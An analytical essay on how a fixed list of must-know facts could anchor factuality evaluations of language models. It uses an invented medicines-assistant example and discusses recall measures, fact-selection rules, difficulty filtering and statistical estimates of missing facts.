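# Can a Reference Set of Must-Know Facts Anchor Factuality Evaluations?

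## What a reference set of must-know facts is for

A language model is an AI system that produces text, and a factuality evaluation measures how many of its statements are true. People who buy or regulate these models often want a simpler verdict on whether a model is factually reliable, but nobody can check that verdict until someone says which facts count. If a model names every capital city correctly but gets the maximum dose of a common painkiller wrong, a geography teacher and a pharmacist would grade it differently. A reference set specifies in advance which facts count. It is a fixed list of facts with accepted answers, and evaluators judge models against it. A must-know fact for a given purpose is one that a model has to state correctly to be fit for that purpose.

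The proposal sets a testable requirement that the model answer at least x% of set F correctly and at most y% of it wrongly. In an invented example, a health agency plans to offer an assistant that answers questions about the medicines authorised in one country, and it tests the assistant on a list of 2,000 facts, such as active ingredients, maximum daily doses and dangerous combinations. With illustrative values of 95 for x and 1 for y, the assistant must get at least 1,900 facts right and may get at most 20 wrong. It may decline to answer the remaining 80 if it is unsure, which researchers call abstention.

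The second percentage matters because a model can raise its number of right answers simply by guessing more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a recent case. The test was closed-book, meaning that the model had no search or documents and answered from what it had learned in training. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, correct minus incorrect, was 0.57. A model with 60% right and 3% wrong would earn that score, and so would one with 78% right and 21% wrong, but only the first is a plausible source of advice on doses. On the same benchmark, *Behold Mythos!* reports, the related model Claude Fable 5 ranked first for facts recalled and 15th at avoiding wrong answers where it could have declined. (The main alternative to a list, calibration, looks at whether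 a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.)

### Facts and the ideal list

The usual unit for counting facts is the triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). A store of such facts is a knowledge base. Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, is a large one, with over 100 million items. Most of the invented agency's list fits the triple format easily, since a maximum dose links one medicine to one number, but advice with several conditions fits less well.

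No knowledge base holds everything. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes what is missing by comparing the actual knowledge base, K, with an ideal one, Kⁱ, which would contain every true statement in a chosen domain. The ideal is hypothetical, and for some subjects it makes no sense. Albert Einstein played the violin as a hobby, but no list of his hobbies could be complete, because nobody has said what counts as a hobby and whether going for walks or eating chocolate would qualify. The member states of the United Nations, by contrast, form a definite list. In the medicines example, so do the active ingredients of all authorised products, but their "important side effects" do not until the agency defines "important". A reference set's scope is the stated body of facts it sets out to cover, and the ideal list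 exists only where that scope is precisely defined.

The formal definitions use a selection condition, σ, which picks out all triples of a certain pattern, such as (Marie Curie, won award, anything). The knowledge base is complete for σ if it yields exactly what the ideal one would:

σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)

Recall is the corresponding fraction:

recall = |σ(K)| / |σ(Kⁱ)|

where the bars mean "number of triples in". In the worked example that Razniewski and colleagues give, Curie received 37 awards and the knowledge base lists two, so recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5.4%. The same knowledge base is complete for her place of birth, so a figure for recall means little without its selection condition. The number 37 also had to come from outside the knowledge base. Where nobody has counted, statistical methods can sometimes estimate the total. The definitions assume that everything in K is true,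 which the compiler of a reference set has to establish separately.

Evaluators also need a rule for statements that are absent from the list. Suppose someone asks the knowledge base whether Curie was an Australian citizen, and it contains no triple to that effect. Under the closed-world assumption, anything absent is false, so the answer is no. Under the open-world assumption, absence proves nothing, so the answer is "unknown". The closed-world assumption suits a company's register of its own employees, but most large knowledge bases built from the web need the open-world assumption, and a reference set usually does too. If the invented assistant mentions a side effect that is not among the 2,000 facts, the evaluator cannot mark the statement false for that reason alone. The exception is any part of the list that the agency knows to be complete. If the list includes every authorised medicine,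 then a product missing from it is not authorised, and an assistant that claims otherwise is wrong.

### Three percentages, one name

Small numbers help distinguish three measures. Suppose that 50 true facts about one medicine in the invented example fall within the scope. The reference set contains ten of them, and the assistant states nine of the ten correctly. When the evaluator then asks for everything it knows about the medicine, the assistant makes 20 statements, 15 of which are supported by the evidence.

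| Measure | What it compares | Invented medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Set recall | Facts in the reference set, out of all true facts in the scope | 10 of 50 = 20% |
| Model coverage | Facts the model states correctly, out of those in the reference set | 9 of 10 = 90% |
| Precision | Statements that the evidence supports, out of all the model makes | 15 of 20 = 75% |

The 90% score measures the assistant's performance on ten facts and leaves the other 40 untested. Set recall depends only on the list, so it would stay at 20% even if the agency switched to a better assistant.

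Researchers use the word "recall" for more than one of these. In the survey by Razniewski and colleagues it means set recall, but in *Beyond Questions*, by Giordano and Razniewski (2026), it means model coverage. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses it for the share of reference facts that a long answer contains, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses it in the everyday sense of remembering.

Confusing these measures matters in practice because they can differ widely. Giordano and Razniewski asked 20 models to list everything they knew about subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, and checked the output against reference facts from Wikipedia and the web. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8%, with a model coverage of 8.9%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest model coverage, 34.9%, with a precision of 64.0%. They conclude that the main weakness of current models is how much they fail to state.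 The results support this for what models volunteer, but are weaker evidence about what they could answer if asked. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covered 17.2% of the reference facts on its low reasoning setting and 30.6% on its high one, with no additional training. The coverage figures are also shares of a reference set whose own set recall is well short of complete, since 20 web documents on a subject held, on average, 41% of the information in a collection of 200.

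### A list to master or a sample to learn from

A reference set can do two different jobs, and *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008) describes both. An editor choosing interns gives applicants a 40-word vocabulary test to estimate how many thousands of words each one knows. This is sampling use, in which the set stands for a larger body of facts. A teacher who tests a class on last week's word list wants to know only whether the pupils have learned that list. This is requirement use, in which every fact in the set has to be known.

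Statisticians who work on AI evaluation make a similar separation. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement by the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). It notes that two models can differ significantly in the first and not in the second. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) takes the sampling view, treating an evaluation's questions as a draw from an unseen "super-population". The choice of view changes the error bars. If the 2,000 medicine facts were a random draw and the assistant got 90% of them right, its accuracy on the larger body would lie within about 1.3 percentage points of that, with 95% confidence (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000) ≈ 0.013). Under requirement use there is no larger body, so there is no such margin, although the assistant may still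 answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

Omissions also matter more under requirement use, where the scope is the must-know facts themselves and any fact the compilers forget goes untested. A random sample, by contrast, can leave out 98% of its scope and still support a good estimate.

An assistant can be required to know the 2,000 facts, but I would not use its score on them to judge how it handles everything else. Even if nobody cheats, the score is likely to overstate the assistant's knowledge of other facts. Experts choose must-know facts because they are important, and important facts probably appear more often in the text from which models learn. A random sample would contain more obscure facts.

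The two uses differ most when the assistant's developer obtains the 2,000 facts and trains the model on all of them. This is welcome under requirement use, since the agency wanted the assistant to know them, but under sampling use the score no longer supports an inference about what else the model knows. Koretz imagines someone who stops every applicant on the way to the vocabulary test and teaches them the 40 words. Their scores rise but their vocabularies hardly change, and the editor learns nothing about who has the larger one. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar experiment on language models. BART, a small older model, scored above 95% on nine test collections after training on them, but 8.8% on the one left out, the exam benchmark MMLU. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would earn about 25%, so BART probably failed at the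 answer format as well as the content. The drop therefore exaggerates the gap in knowledge, but the scores above 95% clearly did not indicate how the model would do beyond its training material.

Even under requirement use, "harmless" needs two qualifications. The first is that the model has to learn the fact, not just the expected reply to one wording of the question. Koretz makes a similar point about pupils. Those who study the tested words do know them, but those who learn tricks for multiple-choice questions can appear to know more than they do, even on the tested material.

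The other qualification is that training a model on the list may make it less accurate on facts that are not on the list. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained models further on 8,000 facts that the models could already state correctly and 8,000 that they could not. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on a separate group of facts that they had previously stated correctly fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy held steady when the training contained no new facts. The drop was largest when the new names resembled existing ones, and close to zero when the new names were random identifiers. Medicine names often look alike, so the invented assistant may well be prone to a large drop. Self-distillation, which keeps the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy of itself, cut the drop to about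 two points. The models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the drop may differ in larger ones. Still, a developer who trains on the list should also check facts that are not on it.

### From LAMA to the present

Tests of this kind go back to the LAMA probe, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They took subject-relation-object triples from Wikidata and other sources and turned them into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". A model counted as knowing a fact if it predicted the missing word. BERT-large, the best model they tried, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of some 34,000 Wikidata facts. It reached 74.5% on relations that pair one subject with one object, such as capitals, and 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects. Petroni and colleagues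 regarded these figures as a lower bound on what the models knew, because a model that missed a fact under one wording sometimes got it under another.

Fixed question sets followed. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short questions according to *HalluLens* (2025). Each question has a single indisputable answer, and graders mark responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which gives both percentages the proposal needs. The questions are hard by design, because their writers collected them adversarially against the answers of GPT-4, then a leading model. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* is closer to a must-know list. Its designers sought facts that users care about and limited them to facts that do not change or that carry a date, but they then kept only the questions that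 models still found challenging. That filter makes sense for ranking models but is wrong for setting a requirement, because a maximum dose belongs on the agency's list even if every model already knows it.

Giordano and Razniewski object to all fixed question sets because they test only what their designers chose to ask. This objection is serious when a set is used as a sample, but a set used as a requirement is meant to reflect its designers' choices, so the question there is whether they chose well.

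An anchor in this sense needs four things, and the agency in the invented example would be accountable for each. The first is a scope that the agency can defend to a doctor who asks why one drug interaction is on the list and another is not. The second is a set of gold answers, the ones counted as correct, that are right on the day of the test. The third is a rough estimate of how many must-know facts the list omits, since even a perfect score doesn't measure knowledge of those. The fourth is a justified pass mark, because at 95% the assistant can pass while failing to state 100 facts that the agency itself has called must-know.

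## Choosing the facts a model must know

The agency needs a selection rule to explain to a doctor why it listed one drug interaction and left out another. Designers of existing tests have picked facts because users ask about them, because many people read about the subject, because the field accounts for a large share of wages, or because schools teach them. Designers can also pick facts by how much harm an error would do or by how much experts agree, though both are rarer. Most of these designers wanted to compare models rather than certify one, and that aim affected which facts they kept.

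### The rules and their assumptions

The obvious way to choose the facts is to start from what people ask. FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, has 2,104 questions, half of them public and half private. Its designers began with questions that many users had shown interest in. Popular topics tend to be easy, so they took the least frequent topics from the eligible pool. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to search, drafted an answer to each question, and the designers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the answer. After a further filter for difficulty, three human annotators checked each question and answer and discarded any they found no support for on Wikipedia.

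The Wikipedia rule makes sense for a memory test. Every large developer probably trains on Wikipedia, so a model that misses the answer was most likely trained on it and failed to retain it. But the rule is too narrow for choosing must-know facts, since an agency's dosing tables may not be on Wikipedia. Relying on user interest also assumes that people know what to ask. A patient who has never heard that grapefruit juice interferes with some medicines will not ask about it. The published examples include the home town of the rapper Kevin Abstract, the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene, and the harmonica player on the theme of *The Rockford Files*, a 1970s television series. People did want to know these things, but it is hard to think of a purpose that requires a model to be able to name the harmonica player.

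A related rule selects facts by popularity, measured by readers instead of questions. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a set of 20,000 questions from Wikidata triples in 20 domains. They ranked triples by views of the subject's Wikipedia article during 2021, then took 500 per domain from the most popular quarter and 500 from the least popular. The answer also had to appear in the subject's article. This design suits a comparison of famous and obscure facts, and the models did much worse on the obscure ones. But page views measure interest in a subject, and a fact about a famous person can still be trivial. Facts from the least-read quarter would need some other justification to count as must-know. When Yuan and colleagues checked 2,000 of the questions by hand, they also found 201 that were ambiguous or that Wikipedia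 did not support. An evaluator can allow for such errors in a sample, but should not require a model to answer a faulty question.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used economic weight to choose the domains for *AA-Omniscience*, a test of knowledge and of willingness to abstain. The six domains, which include law, health and software engineering, together accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024. They also wanted fields where people increasingly use language models and where the work depends on precise facts. An automated agent then wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics from authoritative publications. Using wages assumes that knowledge is more important when people earn more by applying it, which leaves out first aid at home and most of what parents need to know. A more basic problem is that wages can rank fields but not the facts within them, which were chosen by the agent and its filters.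 Software engineers' total wages are a reason to include programming, but they don't justify asking which JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on "super.prop", one of the published examples.

The literacy test in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026), released in November, comes closer to a must-know set. It covers what a model has to know about a language to help young children learn to read it. For each language, the team chose curriculum documents, teacher guides and pupil books, typically six to eleven in all. Software extracted the facts about the language from each document and recorded the school grade that introduces them, then merged duplicates and drafted questions. One question is how many consonant sounds the letters d and h stand for in the Kiswahili word "fedha" (the answer is one). After selection and expert review,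 135 items remained for Kiswahili, based on Kenyan materials, and 137 for English, based on British ones.

A curriculum has the advantage that a public authority has already decided what children must learn. It also gives reviewers grounds for rejecting a question. The experts rejected items that tested a linguist's expertise instead of a teacher's knowledge, and items on content that schools do not teach. The facts in those items were presumably true, so without a stated purpose the experts could not have called the items wrong. Using a curriculum this way assumes that what pupils must learn is also what a model must know. But a curriculum may well omit what every speaker of the language already knows, and a model could lack that knowledge.

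Choosing by harm means listing a fact because a mistake about it would hurt someone. One way to rank facts is:

priority = how often the question comes up × chance that a wrong answer causes harm × severity of that harm

A medicines regulator would probably think of this rule first, but no prominent factuality benchmark seems to use it. The closest is the literacy test, in which Lelièvre and colleagues labelled each item with the part of reading instruction that an error would corrupt. The label identifies the kind of damage but not its size, and they did not use it to select items. Estimating the size is the hard part, and a benchmark that only ranks models does not need that estimate.

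The remaining rule is to ask a panel which facts matter and keep those that enough members agree on. Experts often help to build test sets, but usually to check whether a question is sound, which is easier than judging whether its answer matters. Even that easier check needs more than one expert. In the Kiswahili review, a specialist in teaching dropped 12 of 150 items, and an early-literacy expert who was a native speaker then dropped three more and edited ten. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the panel members share a background, because they are likely to overlook the same things.

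### Why a hard test is not a must-know set

FACTS Parametric tested its questions on five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and kept only the questions that none of them answered correctly. Jackson and colleagues also tested their questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult, aiming for questions that only an expert in the field could answer. This is good practice for ranking models, because a question that every model gets right costs money to run and doesn't help show which model is better.

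Lelièvre and colleagues applied such a filter to the literacy test by running its draft questions on ten models. All ten correctly answered 217 of the 377 English items and 85 of the 307 Kiswahili items. The team dropped those items, trimmed the rest for difficulty and balance, and kept 140 English and 150 Kiswahili items for expert review. The ranking of the models was the same before and after filtering in both languages.

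The selection changed the level of scores a great deal, which matters when a model has to meet a pass mark. Suppose one of the ten models got 98 of the 140 remaining English items right, or 70%. It had also answered the 217 discarded items correctly, so it would have scored at least (98 + 217) / 377, or 84%, on the full pool. A school that required 80% would reject the model based on the remaining items but accept it based on the full pool. The selection also removed the Kiswahili pool's few items from Grade 0, the pre-primary level. That loss matters little for comparing models, but a tutor for beginning readers arguably needs those facts more than any others.

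The underlying mistake would be to treat a property of current models as a property of the fact. Models also tend to learn important facts better than unimportant ones, so the filter probably removes a larger share of the important facts.

Facts that every tested model knows, such as the maximum dose of a common painkiller, are still worth keeping in the set. The test shows only that a particular panel knew them at a particular time. The agency may later choose a smaller and cheaper model, or its supplier may train the model further and damage what it knew, as Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found can happen. Software engineers likewise keep running tests that their programs passed long ago, because a later change can break what used to work.

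A model's score can change when only the questions do, as AA-Omniscience shows. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions in place of 6,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it filtered out saturated questions, which models had come to answer too reliably to be informative. It also removed the 600 questions it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models scored lower as a result. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page that reports the results, attributes the fall to the removal of saturated questions and notes that the models had not got worse. Some of the fall may have come from the other changes, but those were also changes to the questions.

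Suppose a model correctly answers 40 of the 100 questions on a test, including 20 that every model gets right. If the designers delete those 20, the model has 20 right out of 80, and its accuracy falls from 40% to 25%. If a health agency's contract required 35%, the supplier would now be in breach even though the model had not changed. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. That warning is enough for a leaderboard, but a requirement has to mean the same thing from one year to the next, so the agency should remove a fact only when it stops being true or stops mattering.

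### Must-know for what?

All of these rules depend on an idea of what the facts are for, and there is an argument that they have to:

1. To call a fact must-know is to claim that a model without it will fail at something.
2. What the model fails at, and how badly, depends on what people use it for.
3. For any fact, there is some legitimate use in which a model can do without it.
4. Therefore no fact is must-know in itself, but only for a given use.

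The first premise seems right for a health agency deciding whether to buy a product, but someone might reject it by pointing to education. Many people think everyone should know that the Earth goes round the Sun, whether or not it ever helps them, because understanding the world is good for its own sake. That is a reasonable ideal for a person, but it is harder to see what it would mean for a product.

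The second premise is the least controversial. Different users need different lists, even for the same medicines, because a pharmacist will notice some wrong answers that a patient would act on.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A chess tutor can manage without knowing maximum doses, but it is less clear what a model could do without knowing that a week has seven days. The medicines assistant needs that fact to turn a weekly dose into a daily one, and a travel assistant needs it to plan a trip. The chess tutor could probably manage without it too, so the premise holds, but only because some uses are unusually narrow. A critic could therefore reply that some facts serve nearly every purpose, and that those could make up a general must-know list.

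In symbols, let F(p) be the set of facts that purpose p requires. The argument shows that F(p) changes with p, but not that the sets have nothing in common. A general list would be their intersection:

core = F(p₁) ∩ F(p₂) ∩ F(p₃) ∩ …

Adding a purpose can shrink this core but never enlarge it, so a single narrow use, such as the chess tutor, is enough to remove most of its facts. Requiring a fact to serve only, say, 90% of purposes would preserve more of the core, but someone would still have to list the purposes and decide whether answering medical questions counts for more than tutoring chess. The compiler of a general list therefore still makes a judgement about purposes, though readers may not see it.

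Two existing lists show how far the reply can go. Volunteers on the English-language Wikipedia maintain lists of "vital articles" at five levels, with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 subjects. The shortest includes Earth, life and mathematics, and few people would dispute that a general-purpose model should know something about each. However, the lists name subjects, not facts. An article on mathematics contains hundreds of statements, and its inclusion doesn't indicate which of them a model must get right. The lists are also meant to show volunteers which articles most deserve their work. A medieval dynasty can belong on a list for that purpose, but its inclusion is no reason to fail a medicines assistant that lacks information about it.

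The other list is the appendix to *Cultural Literacy*, a 1987 book by E. D. Hirsch, a professor of English at the University of Virginia. According to an essay in Democracy Journal, Hirsch spent most of the book arguing that a nation needs a common cultural vocabulary and that public schools should teach it. The appendix set out that vocabulary in nearly 5,000 names, phrases, dates and concepts. Education Week's *What Literate Americans Know* (1987) describes how Hirsch compiled it with the historian Joseph Kett and the physicist James Trefil. Each took main responsibility for his own field and drew on indexes, reference books and magazines. The other two then criticised his list, and the three sent the combined list to more than 100 consultants outside academia. Hirsch called the result a "fairly reliable index" of what literate people know and did not claim that it was definitive.

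That claim is more modest than the book's subtitle, *What Every American Needs to Know*. The compilers aimed to represent literate culture as it was, so they chose most items because literate people already knew them. They made an exception only for science, where they chose items partly because they thought Americans ought to know more than they did. Olson (1987) reported in *Hirsch Defends Cultural-Literacy List* that Hirsch tested the list by sending 600 lawyers multiple-choice questions drawn from it, assuming that lawyers are literate. More than 300 replied, with an average score of 92 out of 100. Lawyers who expected to do badly may have been less likely to reply. Even without that problem, the result would show that literate people know these things, but not that anyone needs to.

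Hirsch took an average score of 92 as evidence that he had chosen the right items. The designers of a modern AI benchmark would conclude that the questions were too easy and delete most of them. Both could be right, because Hirsch was trying to identify shared knowledge, while benchmark designers look for differences between models.

The public argument was largely about whose culture the list represented. The Aspen Institute recalls that critics attacked it for being too focused on "dead white men". In 1988 Graywolf Press published *Multi-Cultural Literacy*, a collection of 13 essays by James Baldwin, Carlos Fuentes and others. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Graywolf Annual Five*, presents the collection as a challenge to the canon of Hirsch and of Allan Bloom, another critic of American education. One contributor, Paula Gunn Allen, described what North American Indians had given the country,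 including similarities between the Iroquois and US federal systems of government. These objections could hold even if every item on Hirsch's list were true. The complaint is that three professors at one university had decided what "every American" needed to know, and that people with other backgrounds would have chosen differently. Consulting 100 people does not fully answer this complaint, because they commented on a draft that the three had already written.

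Hirsch argued in his defence that schools were already working from lists without admitting it. According to Olson, he compiled all the authors and skills in three popular school readers, jokingly titled the result "What Every American Does Not Need To Know", and complained that neither Shakespeare nor the Greek myths appeared in any of them. His argument is a good one and applies equally to models. An evaluator who refuses to name the must-know facts still has to choose questions, and that choice favours certain facts whether or not anyone defends it. This justifies publishing a list, but does little to justify Hirsch's in particular.

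A later project, the Aspen Institute's *Tell Us What Every American Should Know*, used a different method of selection. The organisers asked people around the country to send in their own top-ten lists, then combined them into a national one. This gives more people a say but introduces a different bias. People asked for ten items will name what strikes them as significant, and may all leave out something so basic that nobody thinks to mention it, which would be a serious omission from a reference set.

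The reply therefore works for a small core of very general facts that a buyer could require any model to know. It does not work for lists of thousands of items, where the choice of facts depends on a purpose and on who defines that purpose. Testing for the core is also unlikely to decide many purchases, because most leading models presumably know nearly all of it already.

### Scopes that cannot be closed

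Even when the purpose of a reference set is clear, its scope may not be. Razniewski and colleagues show that listing kinds of people raises the same problem as listing someone's hobbies. For example, a set covering a country's scientists could include everyone with a doctorate or only people employed as scientists, and the compiler must also decide whether to count a freelancer who makes an important discovery. Until the compiler decides, the share of the country's scientists that the set contains is undefined. This problem doesn't arise for a list of United Nations member states, because the United Nations decides its own membership. Nor does it arise for a list of a country's mountains above 1,000 metres or its universities that can award doctorates.

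Razniewski and colleagues suggest closing an open scope by narrowing it, for example to hobbies that people pursue in a registered association or to scientists employed at a research institution. They acknowledge that this limits what the list can cover. The omissions can be considerable. A list of scientists employed at research institutions in 1905 would leave out Albert Einstein, who published the special theory of relativity that year while working at the patent office in Bern.

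The invented agency faces this choice when it defines "important side effects". If it counts only those that affect at least one patient in ten, it can take a definite list from the product information, but that list would include mild headaches and leave out a reaction that kills one patient in 20,000. Counting any effect that has led to a hospital admission would include the fatal reaction, but someone would have to establish what caused each admission. The definition that is easiest to check may include the wrong effects, and the agency should accept one that is harder to check where the difference involves deaths.

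The selection rules also differ in whether they set a closed scope. A curriculum sets a closed or nearly closed scope once the compiler has fixed the documents, and so do page views once there is a fixed store of triples and a cut-off. "Facts that users care about" and "facts that matter in law" have no such boundary, so a set built on them can be large and useful, but no one can calculate what fraction of the whole it covers.

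### Two lists for one medicines assistant

The rules would select different facts for the invented medicines assistant. Economic weight might favour the medicines with the highest sales, including cancer treatments that specialists give in hospital and patients rarely manage alone. Page views would favour whatever is in the news. A curriculum rule could use the syllabus for training pharmacists, which would be thorough but include much that no patient needs. The most revealing comparison is between choosing facts by what users ask and choosing them by the harm an error would do, because the agency could plausibly defend either rule.

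Suppose the agency has a year of questions from its telephone helpline, and a panel has estimated how many serious injuries 1,000 wrong answers about each fact would cause. The figures are invented.

| Fact | Questions a year | Serious injuries per 1,000 wrong answers | Injuries a year if the answer is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a hay-fever tablet causes drowsiness | 9,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
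| Maximum daily dose of a common painkiller | 6,000 | 5 | 30 |
| Whether a cough syrup contains sugar | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Whether to take an antibiotic with food | 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| That patients take an arthritis medicine weekly, not daily | 150 | 120 | 18 |
| Whether a blood thinner is safe with an antifungal | 80 | 100 | 8 |

If the list had room for only three facts, ranking by questions would select those about the hay-fever tablet, the painkiller and the cough syrup, while ranking by harm would select those about the painkiller, the arthritis medicine and the blood thinner. Only the painkiller's maximum dose appears on both lists. Every leading model can probably state it correctly, so a difficulty filter like the one used for FACTS Parametric would remove it.

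The harm ranking also depends on who the users are. Suppose the agency offers the same assistant to pharmacists, who ask the same questions but catch 99% of the wrong answers about the four everyday products and half of those about the other two. The expected injuries from an error about the painkiller fall from 30 to 0.3, while those for the arthritis medicine and the blood thinner fall only to 9 and 4. The painkiller therefore drops from first to third in the ranking.

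Harm is the better rule for a list that works as a requirement, because the agency will have to explain any omission after someone has been hurt. But the formula gives zero priority to any danger that patients haven't asked about, such as a medicine that came on the market last week or a combination they don't know is risky. The panel needs the power to add such facts directly, with a written reason. The agency should also publish its estimates, so that a doctor who thinks it has underrated an interaction can challenge the figure of 100 injuries per 1,000 wrong answers with evidence for a different one. Hirsch's appendix gave no reasons for individual items, so critics had little to dispute except the selection as a whole and the people who made it.

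## Estimating how much the reference set is missing

A panel can add a dangerous interaction to the list only if one of its members thinks of it, so the agency also needs an estimate of how many facts everyone has overlooked. Calculating set recall requires the total number of true facts within the scope, which nobody has counted. The agency can count authorised medicines exactly from a register, but no register contains every serious interaction between them.

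The list may be missing a whole item, such as an interaction that none of its compilers knew about, or it may include a medicine but omit some of the facts about it. Researchers who study knowledge bases face both problems and have borrowed several of their methods from ecologists, who often have to estimate how many animals they have not seen.

### Two lists and their overlap

Ecologists call the simplest method mark and recapture. In an illustration by Razniewski and colleagues, a biologist catches seven fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. The next day, 40% of the fish in the net have marks. If marked and unmarked fish are equally easy to catch, the seven marked fish make up about 40% of the population, so the pond holds roughly 7 / 0.4, or about 17 fish. (In the illustration it holds 18.)

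A second list can take the place of the second catch. In the invented example, the agency obtains a list of 400 serious interactions from a hospital network and a list of 300 from a university, and finds that 240 interactions are on both. The hospital list therefore contains 240 / 300, or 80%, of the university's entries. If the university's compilers worked independently, and every interaction had the same chance of getting onto their list, their entries are a fair sample of all serious interactions. The hospital list should then contain about 80% of the total as well. With A and B for the lengths of the two lists, m for the number of shared entries and N for the unknown total:

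m / B ≈ A / N, so N ≈ A × B / m = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500

The merged list has 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 entries, so its set recall is 460 / 500, or 92%. The hospital list lacks 20% of the interactions and the university list lacks 40%, so 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the 500, or 40 interactions, should be missing from both.

The usual formula for sampling error gives a margin of only about 18 interactions either way. That margin doesn't account for error from a false assumption, and the assumption here is doubtful. Both groups of compilers probably read the same journals, so both will tend to include well-known interactions and miss obscure ones. The next table shows a different hypothetical case in which the agency would get exactly the same two lists.

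| Interactions | True number | On the hospital list | On the university list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 400 | 360 | 264 | 360 × 264 / 400 ≈ 238 |
| Obscure | 600 | 40 | 36 | 40 × 36 / 600 ≈ 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 240 |

The agency would again count 400, 300 and 240 and estimate a total of 500. But the true total is 1,000, so the merged list has a set recall of 46%, half of what the agency believes. A shared preference for famous items always lowers the estimated total by increasing the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

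Lists with different specialities have the opposite problem. If one list covers HIV medicines and another covers cancer medicines, they will share few entries even if each is complete in its own field, and the formula will return a total that is far too high. The Danish study *Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years* collected data from 15 interaction databases and found little overlap. It suggests this is partly because the databases focus on different diseases or complications, such as HIV, cancer or heart rhythm disturbances.

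Real lists overlap much less than the invented ones. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* found 2,801 interactions in both public sources, 6,591 only in NDF-RT and 8,751 only in DrugBank. The formula gives an estimated total of about 38,700 interactions and a set recall of 47% for the merged list. Differences in scope, such as DrugBank's lack of vaccine interactions, explained only a small part of the mismatch. Some of the other unmatched entries may be true interactions that one source missed, but some may be entries that the other source's editors considered and rejected. The formula treats both kinds as omissions, so wrong entries inflate the estimated total.

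A third list makes it possible to check the assumption, because each pair of lists gives its own estimate and the three should roughly agree if the assumption holds. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (2022) reports the counts needed for this check for the British National Formulary, the French Thesaurus and the American database Micromedex, which together list 121,351 interacting pairs, 78% of them in only one source. The British and French sources imply a total of about 134,000 pairs, the French and American ones about 215,000, and the British and American ones about 233,000. These are too far apart to be estimates of the same quantity. One obvious reason is that Micromedex covers 1,967 ingredients and the other two about 1,000 each. Close agreement would not have confirmed the assumption, however, because three lists that all over-represent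 well-known interactions could give similar totals that are much too low.

The compilers also need to mean the same thing by "serious". *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* checked one group of patients' medicines against three databases. Stockley's rated 264 potential interactions as severe, while MediQ listed more interactions overall but rated only ten as severe. MediQ rated 110 of Stockley's severe interactions as mild. An agency that took each database's severe entries would be comparing two definitions, and could infer almost nothing from the overlap about what both had missed. It should write its own definition and have the same reviewers apply it to every source before counting the overlap.

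### Many reports instead of two lists

Lists are scarce, but many separate observations can serve the same purpose. In another hypothetical exercise, the agency asks 20 hospital pharmacists to report 50 serious interactions each. The 1,000 reports cover 450 different interactions, and 100 of these appear in only one report.

The Good-Turing estimate, which theorists have also used to explain why language models make things up, relies on the items seen only once. If 100 of 1,000 reports name an interaction that nobody else has reported, then about one in ten further reports would probably name a new one. With n for the number of reports and f₁ for the number of interactions reported once, the known interactions account for this share of what pharmacists would report:

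coverage ≈ 1 − f₁ / n = 1 − 100 / 1,000 = 0.9

If every interaction were equally likely to appear in a report, the 450 known ones would also be 90% of all interactions, and the total would be 450 / 0.9 = 500. The estimated total would be infinite if every report named a different interaction, because the estimated coverage would be zero. Without any repeats, the reports would provide no evidence of a limit on the number of interactions.

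Interactions are not equally likely to appear, since pharmacists meet some every week and others once in a career. The Chao estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, corrects for this by adding a term for unevenness. With D for the number of different interactions reported:

N ≈ (D + f₁ × γ²) / coverage

Here γ² measures how much interactions vary in their chance of appearing, and statisticians estimate it from how often each interaction appears. If γ² is 0, the formula reduces to the Good-Turing estimate. If γ² is 1, the same 1,000 reports give an estimate of (450 + 100) / 0.9, or about 611 interactions.

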